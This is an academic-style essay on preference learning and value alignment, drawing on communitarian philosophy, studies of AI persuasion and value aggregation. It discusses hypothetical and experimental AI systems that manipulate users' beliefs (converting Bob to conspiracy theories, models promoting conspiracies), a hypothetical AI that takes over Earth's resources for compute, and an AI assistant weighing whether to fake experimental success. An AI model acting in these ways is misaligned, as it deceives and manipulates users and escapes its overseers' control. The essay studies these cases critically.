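Carroll and colleagues also give an example where the influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she would be tired again.

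Diana's problem is mathematically identical to Bob's, so a rule that depends only on the mathematics must either nudge Diana and convert Bob or leave both alone. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues grant that Diana may have a right not to be bothered, but a designer who believes she does needs an argument about autonomy that goes beyond the numbers.

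Adding more to the description, for example that Bob's new beliefs are false, would work, as it did for the promise. But someone must first decide that falsehood counts against an influence and that Diana's initial reluctance does not. Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer who has chosen how to score whole histories can always rewrite that scoring as an ordinary fixed reward, provided the description of the situation includes the history.

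Defenders of real-time reward can object that the example only looks bad because people dislike conspiracy theories, and that if the numbers are right, believing Bob gains far more than ordinary Bob loses. But this requires comparing two different selves' scores on one scale, and a well-meaning learner has no obvious way to calibrate that scale. It also gives each self a reason to exaggerate. Ordinary Bob could raise his objection from −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, believing Bob could respond with a bigger number, and this would go on indefinitely.

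Learning how a person's values would change is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues sketch a procedure for learning what people with a given θ want by studying those who already have it, assuming that different people can share a θ. An assistant would then predict what the woman would want without her faith by studying people who have lost theirs. A communitarian could fairly reply that people leave a faith in different ways, and that someone who drifted away may miss it, unlike someone who fled.

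### Upbringing fits the numbers too

The example also applies to the fasting woman's childhood. At six she hated the fast, but her parents made her keep it, and she grew into someone who would hate to lose it. If it is wrong to judge a change by the later self's preferences when a machine converts Bob, then her gratitude as an adult can't be the only thing that justifies what her parents did.

Communitarians can't appeal to consent to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of forming people's values. A child can't agree in advance to the values she is raised with, and if those values make her who she is, as communitarians claim, there was no earlier chooser whose agreement her parents could have sought. Anyone who objects to an AI that forms people's values without asking, but approves of a congregation that does the same, needs some other test to distinguish the two.

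Communitarian ideas suggest some tests. One is whether the influence can work openly. Her parents could tell her what they were doing and why without undermining the lesson, whereas a system that slips conspiracy theories into Bob's feed depends on his not noticing. Another is whether the people who shape someone's values answer for the result. Her parents kept the fast themselves and had to live with her complaints. Kymlicka would add, and Sandel could accept, that she must later be able to question what they taught her.

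These seem like good tests, and the literature on informed preferences mostly lacks them. But an AI system can do better on them than a community. For example, a sect that hides its history from its children is less open than a tutoring program that explains its teaching goals. Parents probably do better on accountability than a company with millions of users, but that is a reason to trust particular relationships rather than communities in general. Asking people how they feel afterwards is not enough either, because some have adapted to oppression.

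*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, shows how hard it is to write such a test down. Its criteria are meant to separate distorted value judgments from genuine moral learning, in which a user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully, and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. Requiring reflection is useful, but requiring a feeling of authenticity is a weaker test, because the believing Bob would have that feeling.

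The same problem arises for whole populations, whose values shift with new generations and sudden changes in circumstances. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the work of Carroll and colleagues to populations. It studies how strongly AI systems should be aligned when circumstances change, and how this depends on who is connected to whom and how much people differ. Lock-in could be worse at this scale, since a congregation whose members all rely on assistants trained on last year's customs might find it harder to reform those customs.

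### How much AI changes what people think

How much these examples matter in practice depends on whether AI systems change people's values. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found a modest effect on opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favored social media called it good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. When the assistant disagreed with the writer's own view, only 30 percent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

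The survey came right after the writing task, so it doesn't show that the effect lasted. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) later found the same effect on weightier topics, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most users were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

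Moral judgments may change too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated on a nine-point scale how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating for acts the chatbot had defended had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Among 26 people, the average for acts it had condemned had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that talked about other things.

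Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle, so drift may partly explain these results. The average rating in the comparison scenarios stayed stable, but it started near the middle, at 5.4, so this is only weak evidence against drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule drift out, but a study that randomly assigned the direction of the chatbot's push would be more persuasive.

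*AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes people in a position close to Bob's. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants also gave higher ratings for being informative and collaborative to models that promoted the theory than to models that debunked it. A company that trained on those ratings would therefore reward a model for persuading people of the theory, as the final-reward notion predicts.

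In the same experiments, however, later corrections reversed the effect, and simply instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Rules about truth can therefore help Bob a lot, though they would not help when someone loses their faith without believing anything false.

In most of these studies, researchers told the AI to push a view. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave no such instruction in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, so their experiment is more informative about ordinary products. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and to draft an email asking for leave. Some participants received suggestions from GPT-4o. On a similarity scale where 1 is the closest match, Indian and American essays scored 0.48 without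 AI and 0.54 with it. With AI, Indians' writing moved toward Americans' unaided style more than Americans' writing moved toward Indians' unaided style.

The change went beyond topics. A program that guessed each writer's country from their emails was right 83 percent of the time when people wrote without AI and 60 percent when they wrote with it. Chance would be about 50 percent. Writing about Diwali without AI, one Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. An essay written with AI described Diwali as "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which would fit almost any holiday.

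This matters to communitarians because people learn what a festival means partly from how others describe it. But the experiment measured writing and did not test whether anyone came to care less about Diwali. Evidence on tastes was limited. Sushi appeared as a favorite food in three of the 36 Indian essays written with AI and in none of the 24 written without it.

The best evidence that AI influence is weak comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, the same chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open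 conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. That seems right for politics, but it is less reassuring about an assistant that a person consults on how to live, because she starts the conversation herself and wants to hear its opinion. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people usually take to drift away from a faith.

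### Constructive Alignment

If AI systems influence values anyway, designers could try to measure the influence and set limits on it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this. They argue that preferences have layers, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and abstract values, that all of these change, and that interaction helps to create them. Their model resembles that of Carroll and colleagues but tracks a person's beliefs separately, as well as the way the system presents its options. The system tries to improve her well-being within five constraints:

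1. Inner coherence: it may not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
2. Reflective endorsement: she should not look back at the end and reject how things went.
3. Bounded influence: it may not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
4. Epistemic integrity: it may not increase the factual errors behind her preferences.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

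Together, these constraints handle Bob's case better than any of the eight notions. Believing Bob would pass reflective endorsement, but epistemic integrity forbids making him believe falsehoods. Unlike ParetoUD, the constraints also allow for a tutor or a trainer. Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD for this, saying that in real situations it would probably often recommend doing nothing.

The fasting woman is a harder case. Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors and deliberately excludes moral disagreement. Inner coherence, as defined, measures how much the layers disagree, so an assistant could satisfy it by helping her resist lunch or by weakening her faith until eating lunch no longer bothered her. Once she had lost her faith, she might well endorse the result. Preventing this therefore depends mostly on bounded influence.

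Bounded influence compares her expected preferences under the assistant with those under a baseline, and limits both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose she values the fast at 1 and would continue to do so without the assistant, but its lunch suggestions lower that value by 0.05 a week. Over four weeks the gaps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which sum to 0.5. If each gap is limited to 0.2, the assistant would have to stop making the suggestions before the fifth week.

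The formula has flaws that a later version could repair. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each gap to control how quickly preferences change, but the assistant could open the whole gap of 0.2 in one day. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to raise the value of the fast to 2 or cut it to 0 would pass with a gap of zero, because the expected value would still be 1.

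Researchers can measure influence, at least on groups. Kalla's experiment compared people who used a persuasive chatbot with people who used an ordinary one, which is roughly what bounded influence requires. Grading the assistant's replies is easier than running an experiment. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) deducts five points when an assistant directly pressures a user to abandon a stated value, and three when it uses subtle tactics such as unsolicited counterarguments. This would catch some manipulation, but it would also penalize counterarguments like those a good teacher or friend offers unasked.

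Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch, without experiments, and leave the limits and the baseline for others to choose. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, and they concede that "no intervention" is a poor standard where a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. The choice of baseline therefore largely determines which influence counts as legitimate. If the woman's congregation is shrinking and her own attachment would fade within a few years, an assistant that reminds her of fast days and puts her in touch with other members moves her away from the no-intervention baseline, but it may hardly influence her at all compared with what her parents or elders would have done.

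## Can choices reveal the standards of a practice?

The fasting woman's parents and elders made her want to keep the fast and taught her what keeping it properly involves. If the standards claim is true and she can be wrong about this, an assistant could learn exactly how she likes to fast and still not know how to help her fast well.

### The child who played for candy

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives the best-known account of such standards. He calls a cooperative activity a practice when it is complex enough to have its own standards of excellence, and when people who try to meet those standards gain goods that only the activity offers. Chess and farming are practices, but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* reports these examples and says that MacIntyre is vague about where the boundary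 lies.

MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for a weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. With luck, he will later come to value things specific to chess, such as its kind of strategic imagination, and if he cheats then, he will defeat only himself.

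Candy is what MacIntyre calls an external good, like money or fame. There are always other ways to get it, and when one person has more, there is usually less for everyone else. The strategic imagination that chess demands is an internal good, which people can get only by playing chess or something very like it. A well-played game also benefits the loser and anyone who studies it afterwards. MacIntyre adds that people can recognize internal goods only through experience of the practice, and that those without it are "incompetent thereby as judges of internal goods".

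Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the child wins 30 percent of his games when he plays fairly and 90 percent when he cheats. Measured in cents, fair play is worth 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 65 to him and cheating is worth 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95. An assistant that has learned his preferences correctly will whisper moves to him. A year later, he might value a fair game at an extra 60 cents and a game he cheats in at nothing extra. Fair play would then be worth 125 cents and cheating still 95, so the assistant should teach him. But if it whispered moves for the whole first year, he may never have played enough real chess to develop that preference for fair play.

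A preferentist can appeal to the child's informed preferences, meaning what he would want if he knew what good chess is like. This is a reasonable answer, but the child can't learn that from a lecture. The machine would have to predict what he would want after a year of serious play, probably by studying children who had done so. It would then be treating experienced players as better judges than beginners, which is most of what MacIntyre wanted. The two positions still differ over a child who learns to play well but still cares only about candy. The preferentist would say he has made no mistake, while MacIntyre would say he is missing a real good that chess offers.

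The blog post *Alasdair MacIntyre on how ethically lost we are* (2024) quotes a passage in which MacIntyre applies this beyond games, to housework, geometry, furniture making and string quartets. He argues that people learn the standards of each activity only by taking part in it, and that their desires change as they learn.

Newcomers therefore have to accept other people's judgment at first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that someone who simply declares herself a grandmaster puts herself outside the practice of chess. With experience, newcomers can help change the standards, and players have changed even the rules of chess over the centuries. MacIntyre holds that a tradition in good order includes a continuing argument about what the tradition is for. So its standards can change, and they are not the average of what its members currently like. A machine that imitated the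 congregation's present habits would reproduce how its members fast now, but would miss the reasons they give one another in their long argument about fasting.

MacIntyre's main target in *After Virtue* is emotivism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quoting him, defines as the doctrine that moral judgments are "nothing but expressions of preference". A preferentist need not be an emotivist. She might believe firmly in moral truths and still want machines to serve preferences because she doesn't trust any company to decide which moral beliefs are true. But if a system records a person's judgment, "that was a bad way to keep the fast", as just another dislike, it treats that judgment as an emotivist would.

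### Judging one's own desires

Charles Taylor made a related point about individuals. People weigh their desires against each other, but they also judge some of them worthy and others petty or shameful, which he called strong evaluation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) draws on this idea to define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone who wants to reconnect with an old friend may look for a restaurant that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. She uses both criteria, but she wants to honor only the intimacy for its own sake.

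Suppose the fasting woman enjoys it when neighbors notice that she is fasting, but thinks this enjoyment is vain. An assistant that only weighed her desires might mention her fasts to the neighbors whenever this didn't conflict with her other desires, and she would be horrified. A designer can prevent this by giving the neighbors' admiration a zero or negative weight, so strong evaluation doesn't show that reward functions can't represent what she wants.

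The weight leaves out the word "vain". If the assistant knows that she objects to vanity, it can guess that she would also rather not see her name on the donors' board, which is much harder to guess from her ranking of unnoticed fasts above noticed ones. People can also argue about what counts as vain. A friend might point out that new members find the fast easier when they can see who else is keeping it, and the woman might decide that letting people notice isn't vain after all. A ranking of her own rankings, Sen's idea that the lamb-eater illustrated earlier, would show that she changed her mind but not what persuaded her.

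### Do mathematicians have goals?

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, Grietzer (2026) applies a more radical version of MacIntyre's view to AI. He argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. In his view, people act rationally when they act well by the standards of a practice in a way that helps the practice continue. His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". An artist, for example, promotes art by making good art, and an honest person promotes honesty by honest means.

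His main example is research mathematics, and he relies on an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao about what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many qualities, such as elegant proofs and strong theorems, but thinks the best work is also part of a larger story that leads to more good work. Tao notices that mathematics with one of these qualities tends to produce mathematics with the others, and conjectures that they may all be aspects of a single quality.

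Grietzer thinks it is artificial to read Tao as describing a goal (as much good mathematics as possible) plus a theory about how to reach it. Among the things a mathematician can do *as a mathematician*, the most excellent work is usually also the work that does most for the future of the field, so in ordinary circumstances she would do the same work whether she was following a standard or maximizing a quantity. Grietzer gives an example where the two differ. A billionaire might promise research mathematics 100 billion dollars if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. The long division would be dull mathematics, but doing it would help the field enormously.

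Mathematics also seems to suit MacIntyre's account of tradition. *MacIntyre on rational judgment* (2006) discusses whether mathematicians form the kind of community he has in mind, whose members share a good and keep trying to understand it better.

The practical part of Grietzer's argument compares pursuing a practice's good through the practice itself with pursuing it by other means. A scientist convinced of a theory could spread it by publishing evidence, or by fraud and bribery. If everyone published, the field would filter out most mistakes, but if everyone cheated for the sake of what they believed, the theory with the most ruthless supporters would win. Grietzer concludes that a machine that cares about science should influence it only by doing good science.

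That seems right about science, but it doesn't show that people lack goals. Someone running for the 8:15 train has a goal in the ordinary sense, and so does the child who wants candy. The billionaire's offer also counts against the strong claim, because most mathematicians would surely do the long division, and they would do it for the effects the money would have. A more modest claim still holds, which is that people don't treat the activities they value most as merely a means to some separate result.

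It is also hard to say where a practice ends. A mathematician is doing mathematics when she writes a proof, but it is less clear whether she still is when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to stay awake. Grietzer asks the same about an AI mathematician that opens a programming tool, searches for papers, or takes over the Earth's resources for computing power. He thinks mathematics has natural boundaries that probably exclude the last, but he grants that every practice depends on supporting work such as raising money. This supporting work needs limits too, and he gives the example of an AI marriage counselor on Mars that serves one couple superbly by stripping the Earth to build computers.

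Grietzer's solution is to treat virtues such as kindness and honesty as practices that apply to everything an agent does. This is plausible, but it makes the AI mathematician's safety depend on whether it has learned what kindness is, and its devotion to mathematics contributes little. He sketches how a designer might train for this but reports no experiments.

### A utility function that behaves like a practitioner

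Preferentists can reply, as with other patterns of conduct, that a utility function could reward the conduct itself. If the function assigns 1 to histories in which someone does everything a good mathematician would do and 0 to all others, anyone who maximizes it will behave exactly like a good mathematician. Grietzer concedes this but adds that the function will look unnatural.

His own decision rule is in fact a sum of two utility functions. For a quality x, such as honesty, an agent scores each available action a by

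V(a) = f(x(a)) + g(X(a))

Here x(a) is how honest the action itself is, and X(a) is how much honesty the agent expects from its own later actions if it takes a. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower.

Suppose f, the score for honesty now, can't exceed 10, and g, the score for future honesty, can't exceed 4. An AI research assistant has just run an experiment that failed. Reporting the failure fully scores 9 + 2 = 11. Faking a success would win the assistant a grant for decades of honest research, but would score at most 1 + 4 = 5. Because g is limited, no amount of future honesty can make up for the lie. The assistant could also write a slightly less thorough report and use the time to improve its methods for catching its own errors. That might score 8 + 4 = 12, in which case the assistant would choose it. Like a sensible honest person, it would give up a little honesty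 now for more later, but not a lot.

A practitioner and an ordinary goal-seeker therefore both have utility functions, but the practitioner's function places much of a history's value on the action itself. In an ordinary goal-seeker's function, as Grietzer defines it, a history's value hardly depends on whether the agent performed a particular action, if everything else in the history stays the same.

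But the function leaves out most of what a designer needs to know. The history-based version can't be applied to a new situation until someone works out what a good mathematician would do there. It also makes values harder to infer from behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that assigns a utility of 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits as well as one that values apples more. Grietzer's rule is more informative, but it needs a score for honesty and doesn't supply one.

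A complete utility function also has to rank possible histories that nobody in the practice needs to compare. Grietzer asks whether someone who admires Aristotle above all other philosophers should want to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy. The function must imply an answer, but a philosopher who is only trying to write something good can ignore the question, and it isn't clear that she is missing anything.

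Finally, practitioners revise their standards. Tao thinks mathematicians should continually update and debate what counts as good work in a field. A function written today can allow for this only if it also ranks the possible revisions, which requires a standard for good revisions. A preferentist can keep adding such standards, but each of them comes from the practice.

### Choices as evidence

Defenders of preference learning can give a better reply than the one about histories by agreeing that standards exist and treating people's choices as evidence of them. In the same way, tape measure readings are good evidence of a table's length, even though they don't make the table that length.

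RLHF already infers the standards of a practice from choices if, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observed, its annotators mostly judge whether an answer is good *of its kind*. On this view, a reward model trained on strong players' comparisons of chess moves would model good chess, and the players' tastes would only be a source of error.

If this reply succeeds, the standards claim still counts against preferentism, but not against the techniques of preference learning. It counts against preferentism because the machine is now trying to meet a standard that a user's preference can conflict with. For example, an assistant that has learned what a good chess teacher does will not whisper moves to the child who wants them.

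How well the reply works depends on who does the comparing. Suppose a chess position has two candidate moves, one that captures a rook but slowly loses and a quiet one that wins. Experts pick the winning move 88 percent of the time, but beginners pick it only 40 percent of the time because the capture looks attractive. A majority of three experts is then right 96 percent of the time. Collecting more comparisons from beginners makes their majority more likely to be wrong. A majority of three beginners is right 35 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2 percent.

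A reward model that pools all the comparisons will learn to score the capture higher unless at least 21 percent of the raters are experts. In chess somebody would notice the mistake, because players who follow the model's advice lose. Most advice has no such clear test. If most raters prefer a warm and confident answer about grief to a better but more awkward one, nobody will be able to detect the mistake from the data.

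Asking practitioners could help, but their interests may bias their answers. Doctors know more than their patients about what makes medical advice good, but they also have external goods at stake, such as income and protection from lawsuits, and might favor answers that send everyone to a doctor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that for judgments about harm, it may be better to ask the people the harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. A patient may be unable to judge surgical technique, but she knows better than the surgeon what the recovery was like. This suggestion usefully corrects MacIntyre, since many practices exist for people who don't take part in them.

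Competent raters can also mislead if the designer asks the wrong question. In an example from the same paper, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but they weren't asked what such a model should do. Even answers to the right question may not carry over to other tasks, since a reward model that has learned what makes a good homework explanation hasn't thereby learned what makes a good apology.

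In each case, the designer needs some idea of the standard before she can use the comparisons as evidence of it, because she has to know who is competent and what to ask them. Edelman and colleagues make this point about integrity. To find out whether someone values it, one has to ask about choices such as telling the truth when it would be kinder to lie, and to pick those choices one must already understand what integrity is. Chess clubs and medical schools identify competent people all the time, so the circle isn't vicious. But they do it using the practice's own judgments, so preference learning depends on the practice here too.

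### Why not just write the values down?

If rankings leave out people's reasons, one could ask for them directly. Edelman and colleagues contrast their thick models of value with both preferences and plain text.

They object that a preference ranking looks the same whatever produced it. A man who ranks his career above his relationships may be ambitious, or he may be giving in to pressure from his family. When one group wants more free speech and another wants more moderation, rankings make the disagreement look like a difference in taste, even though each side has arguments the other could answer. When a society comes to reject slavery, rankings show only a change in preferences, because they leave out the moral principles that made the change an improvement.

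Plain text keeps the reasons, and companies already use it to give language models written principles. Edelman and colleagues object that words like "helpful" leave too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a helpful model might provide them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Someone who adds "but be safe" to fix an unrelated problem can't predict whether the model will start to refuse all medical questions. Collecting principles can also reward vagueness. Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model, produced the principle "The AI should be fun".

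This criticism is fair when applied to slogans, but it probably underestimates how much a model can learn from text. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about exams and cheating, and it can use this to interpret "helpful" sensibly, much as a new teacher would. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that relying on a model's own understanding of a word like "wise" could work, but they worry that nobody could then inspect the values it was using or know whether those values were better than average.

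Edelman and colleagues want a structure for values that doesn't dictate their content, and they compare it to a grammar. They describe four ways to build one, each of which would affect how an assistant models the fasting woman:

- Restrict what counts as a value. Solidarity with the poor would count, but avoiding gossip would not, because it is only a means to something else.
- Tie values and norms to real situations and practices. The fast is a norm because members accept it as one, whereas missing lunch when the café closes is only a habit.
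- Test them for some basic fitness, for example whether honesty remains useful from many people's points of view and over time.
- Accept a new value when it improves on an old one, perhaps by correcting an omission or by showing how to balance two values that conflict.

The second of these is closest to MacIntyre, and the last to his view of a tradition as an argument. Their paper's most developed example relies mainly on the first and the last.

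### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tested Moral Graph Elicitation, their method of collecting values. They recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

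A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. Most people begin with rules or slogans, so the chatbot asked what they pay attention to when making similar choices, what good a rule is meant to protect, when they had lived by the value themselves, or whom they admire for living by it. In the abortion case, people who started from a flat instruction to follow the Bible often turned out to care whether the girl could talk to someone with more life experience.

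The chatbot summarized the result as a "values card", a short list of the things a person attends to when living by a value. Values that share a name can therefore have different cards. Two people may both value honesty, for example, but one attends to the strength of the evidence for a statement, and the other to whether the words feel true to who she is. In the trial, 97 percent of participants arrived at a card.

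The team then related the cards to each other. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. When a majority agreed, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. Participants agreed, for example, that helping a user articulate her own understanding is wiser than handing her a list of different viewpoints.

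The team used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values in each context. If some participants judge value A wiser than value B and others judge value D wiser than A, the first group's judgment also counts in D's favor, even though nobody compared D with B. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, rather than by a direct vote.

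The process took a median of 15 minutes. It produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, regardless of how ideological their opening message had been. About 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 percent had gained respect for the other participants. On every relevant question, the method scored higher than two trials of the voting process behind Collective Constitutional AI.

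The figure for fairness was also 89 percent. Participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether its position was fair. Their answers are good evidence that people can accept seeing their value ranked below another, but weaker evidence about the graph as a whole. Their satisfaction also can't show that the standards in the graph are right because, according to the standards claim, people can be content and still be wrong.

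When participants chose which values were wise to apply to their question, they picked cards from other people's interviews on the same question 38.2 percent of the time and cards from the other two questions 38.3 percent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalize to new situations. But we would also expect similar rates if many cards were so general that they suited almost any conversation, which would undercut the claim that the cards give detailed guidance.

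The result most relevant to MacIntyre concerns expertise. The team found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of them. As the team added more participants' judgments, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. People without the experience seem to have recognized a value held by those who had it, and nobody had to decide in advance who the experts were. That would be an impressive answer to the problem of incompetent raters, but the evidence is limited to one value, and most of the women with relevant experience had named other values.

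### How far the graph meets the objection

The moral graph improves on preference learning in the way the standards claim requires. A participant's value is open to correction, since others can judge that a different value better serves the purpose hers was meant to serve. An assistant that used the graph could also say which consideration it was acting on. The graph still relies on text, because a language model has to interpret the phrases on the cards, but these are much more specific than "be helpful".

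One weakness is that a convincing story might sway people, as Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. They had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. A simple test would be to show half the participants a story that runs in the opposite direction, from the supposedly wiser value to the other. If many of them approved of that change too, the arrows would depend more on how persuasively GPT-4 writes than on which value is wiser.

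The participants were also all American, so the agreement across political lines may not extend to countries with very different cultures. The team had not finished training a model on the graph, so the trial measured what people thought of the process, not how an assistant trained on the graph would behave.

A communitarian will object most to the starting point, 500 individuals who each talked to a chatbot alone. They read stories based on one another's values, but they never argued with or taught each other, or had to live with the result. Klingefjord and colleagues report that people could evaluate moral reasoning without having lived through it, but MacIntyre denies that this is possible for the internal goods of a practice. Both may be right about their own examples. Adults have all been children and most have known parents, so they can probably recognize good advice about homework.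 But 500 randomly chosen Americans could not produce a useful graph of what makes a proof elegant, and PageRank could not find expertise that none of them had.

The method does not require strangers, however. The fasting woman's congregation could interview its own members and base the stories on changes they had actually gone through, an improvement Klingefjord and colleagues suggest for future work. The graph might show that members who at first attended to the exact rules came to attend to what they learned about the poor from being hungry. Someone who joined last spring would still have the same say over each story as someone who has fasted for forty years. MacIntyre would expect the newcomer to defer until she had learned enough to argue, which is good advice if the elders understand the fast better than she does, but not if they merely have more power.

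## Adding up preferences or agreeing on norms

Klingefjord and colleagues asked people which values were wiser. Designers whose machines serve many principals usually take a simpler approach, finding out what each person wants and adding up the answers. They could instead ask which norms the machine should follow, including when most people want it to break them.

Adding up preferences and agreeing on norms can lead to different decisions. Suppose ten people at a clinic share an AI assistant that can read patients' records and could pass on gossip about the patients. Seven of them would enjoy the gossip and gain 1 each, and three would hate it and lose 2 each. The sum is 7 − 6 = +1, so an assistant that maximizes the sum passes on the gossip. But if asked what rule a clinic should keep, all ten may name confidentiality.

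### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The main technical argument for adding comes from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes. Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions. Applied to a machine, they are:

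1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory, so a utility function can represent it.
2. The machine's ranking obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the machine. If somebody also ranks it strictly higher, so does the machine.

When all three hold, there are weights for which this formula represents the machine's ranking:

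U(x) = w₁ × U₁(x) + w₂ × U₂(x) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(x)

Uᵢ(x) is the utility of outcome x to person i, and each weight is the same for every outcome. The argument is roughly that the machine must be indifferent whenever everyone else is, so its value for a lottery can depend only on the people's expected utilities. Halving the chance of an outcome halves what it adds to each person's expected utility, so it must also halve what it adds to the machine's. Only a weighted sum meets both conditions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof, but later authors have proved the theorem in several other ways.

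The second condition is open to dispute. Suppose two nurses want Christmas off and only one can have it. With equal weights, giving it to either one or tossing a coin produces the same sum. Many people would call the coin toss fairer and therefore better, but expected utility theory doesn't allow a machine to rank a coin toss above both of its possible results. Greaves cites the economist Peter Diamond, who questioned in 1967 whether a ranking of what is better overall has to obey the theory.

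Adding up preferences also tacitly assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. When people disagree about the future, a plan they all accept in advance may favor whoever turns out to be right, according to Stuart Russell's slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019). Suppose one doctor puts the probability of a flu outbreak at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.2. If they start with equal weights and the outbreak comes, the first doctor's wishes then count four times as much as the second's. Both can accept this beforehand because each expects to be right, but it is hard to see why predicting flu well should make someone's interests matter more.

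The theorem doesn't determine the weights either. A utility function has no natural unit, so doubling all of one person's numbers doesn't change her choices. If the three unhappy staff members' losses count double, the clinic's total falls from +1 to −5, and nobody's choices could show which total is right. Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining someone who doesn't know which person she will be. With an equal chance of being any of the ten, she expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 from the gossip and accepts it. Rawls thought someone in her position would compare the worst outcomes, which are −2 with the gossip and 0 without it, and she would therefore refuse.

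Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among gambles and need not measure how well anyone's life is going. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a meaning precise enough for these utilities to mismeasure. She may be right, but her reply only defends the scale for one person, and a designer still has to compare the utilities of ten people.

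### Machines with many principals

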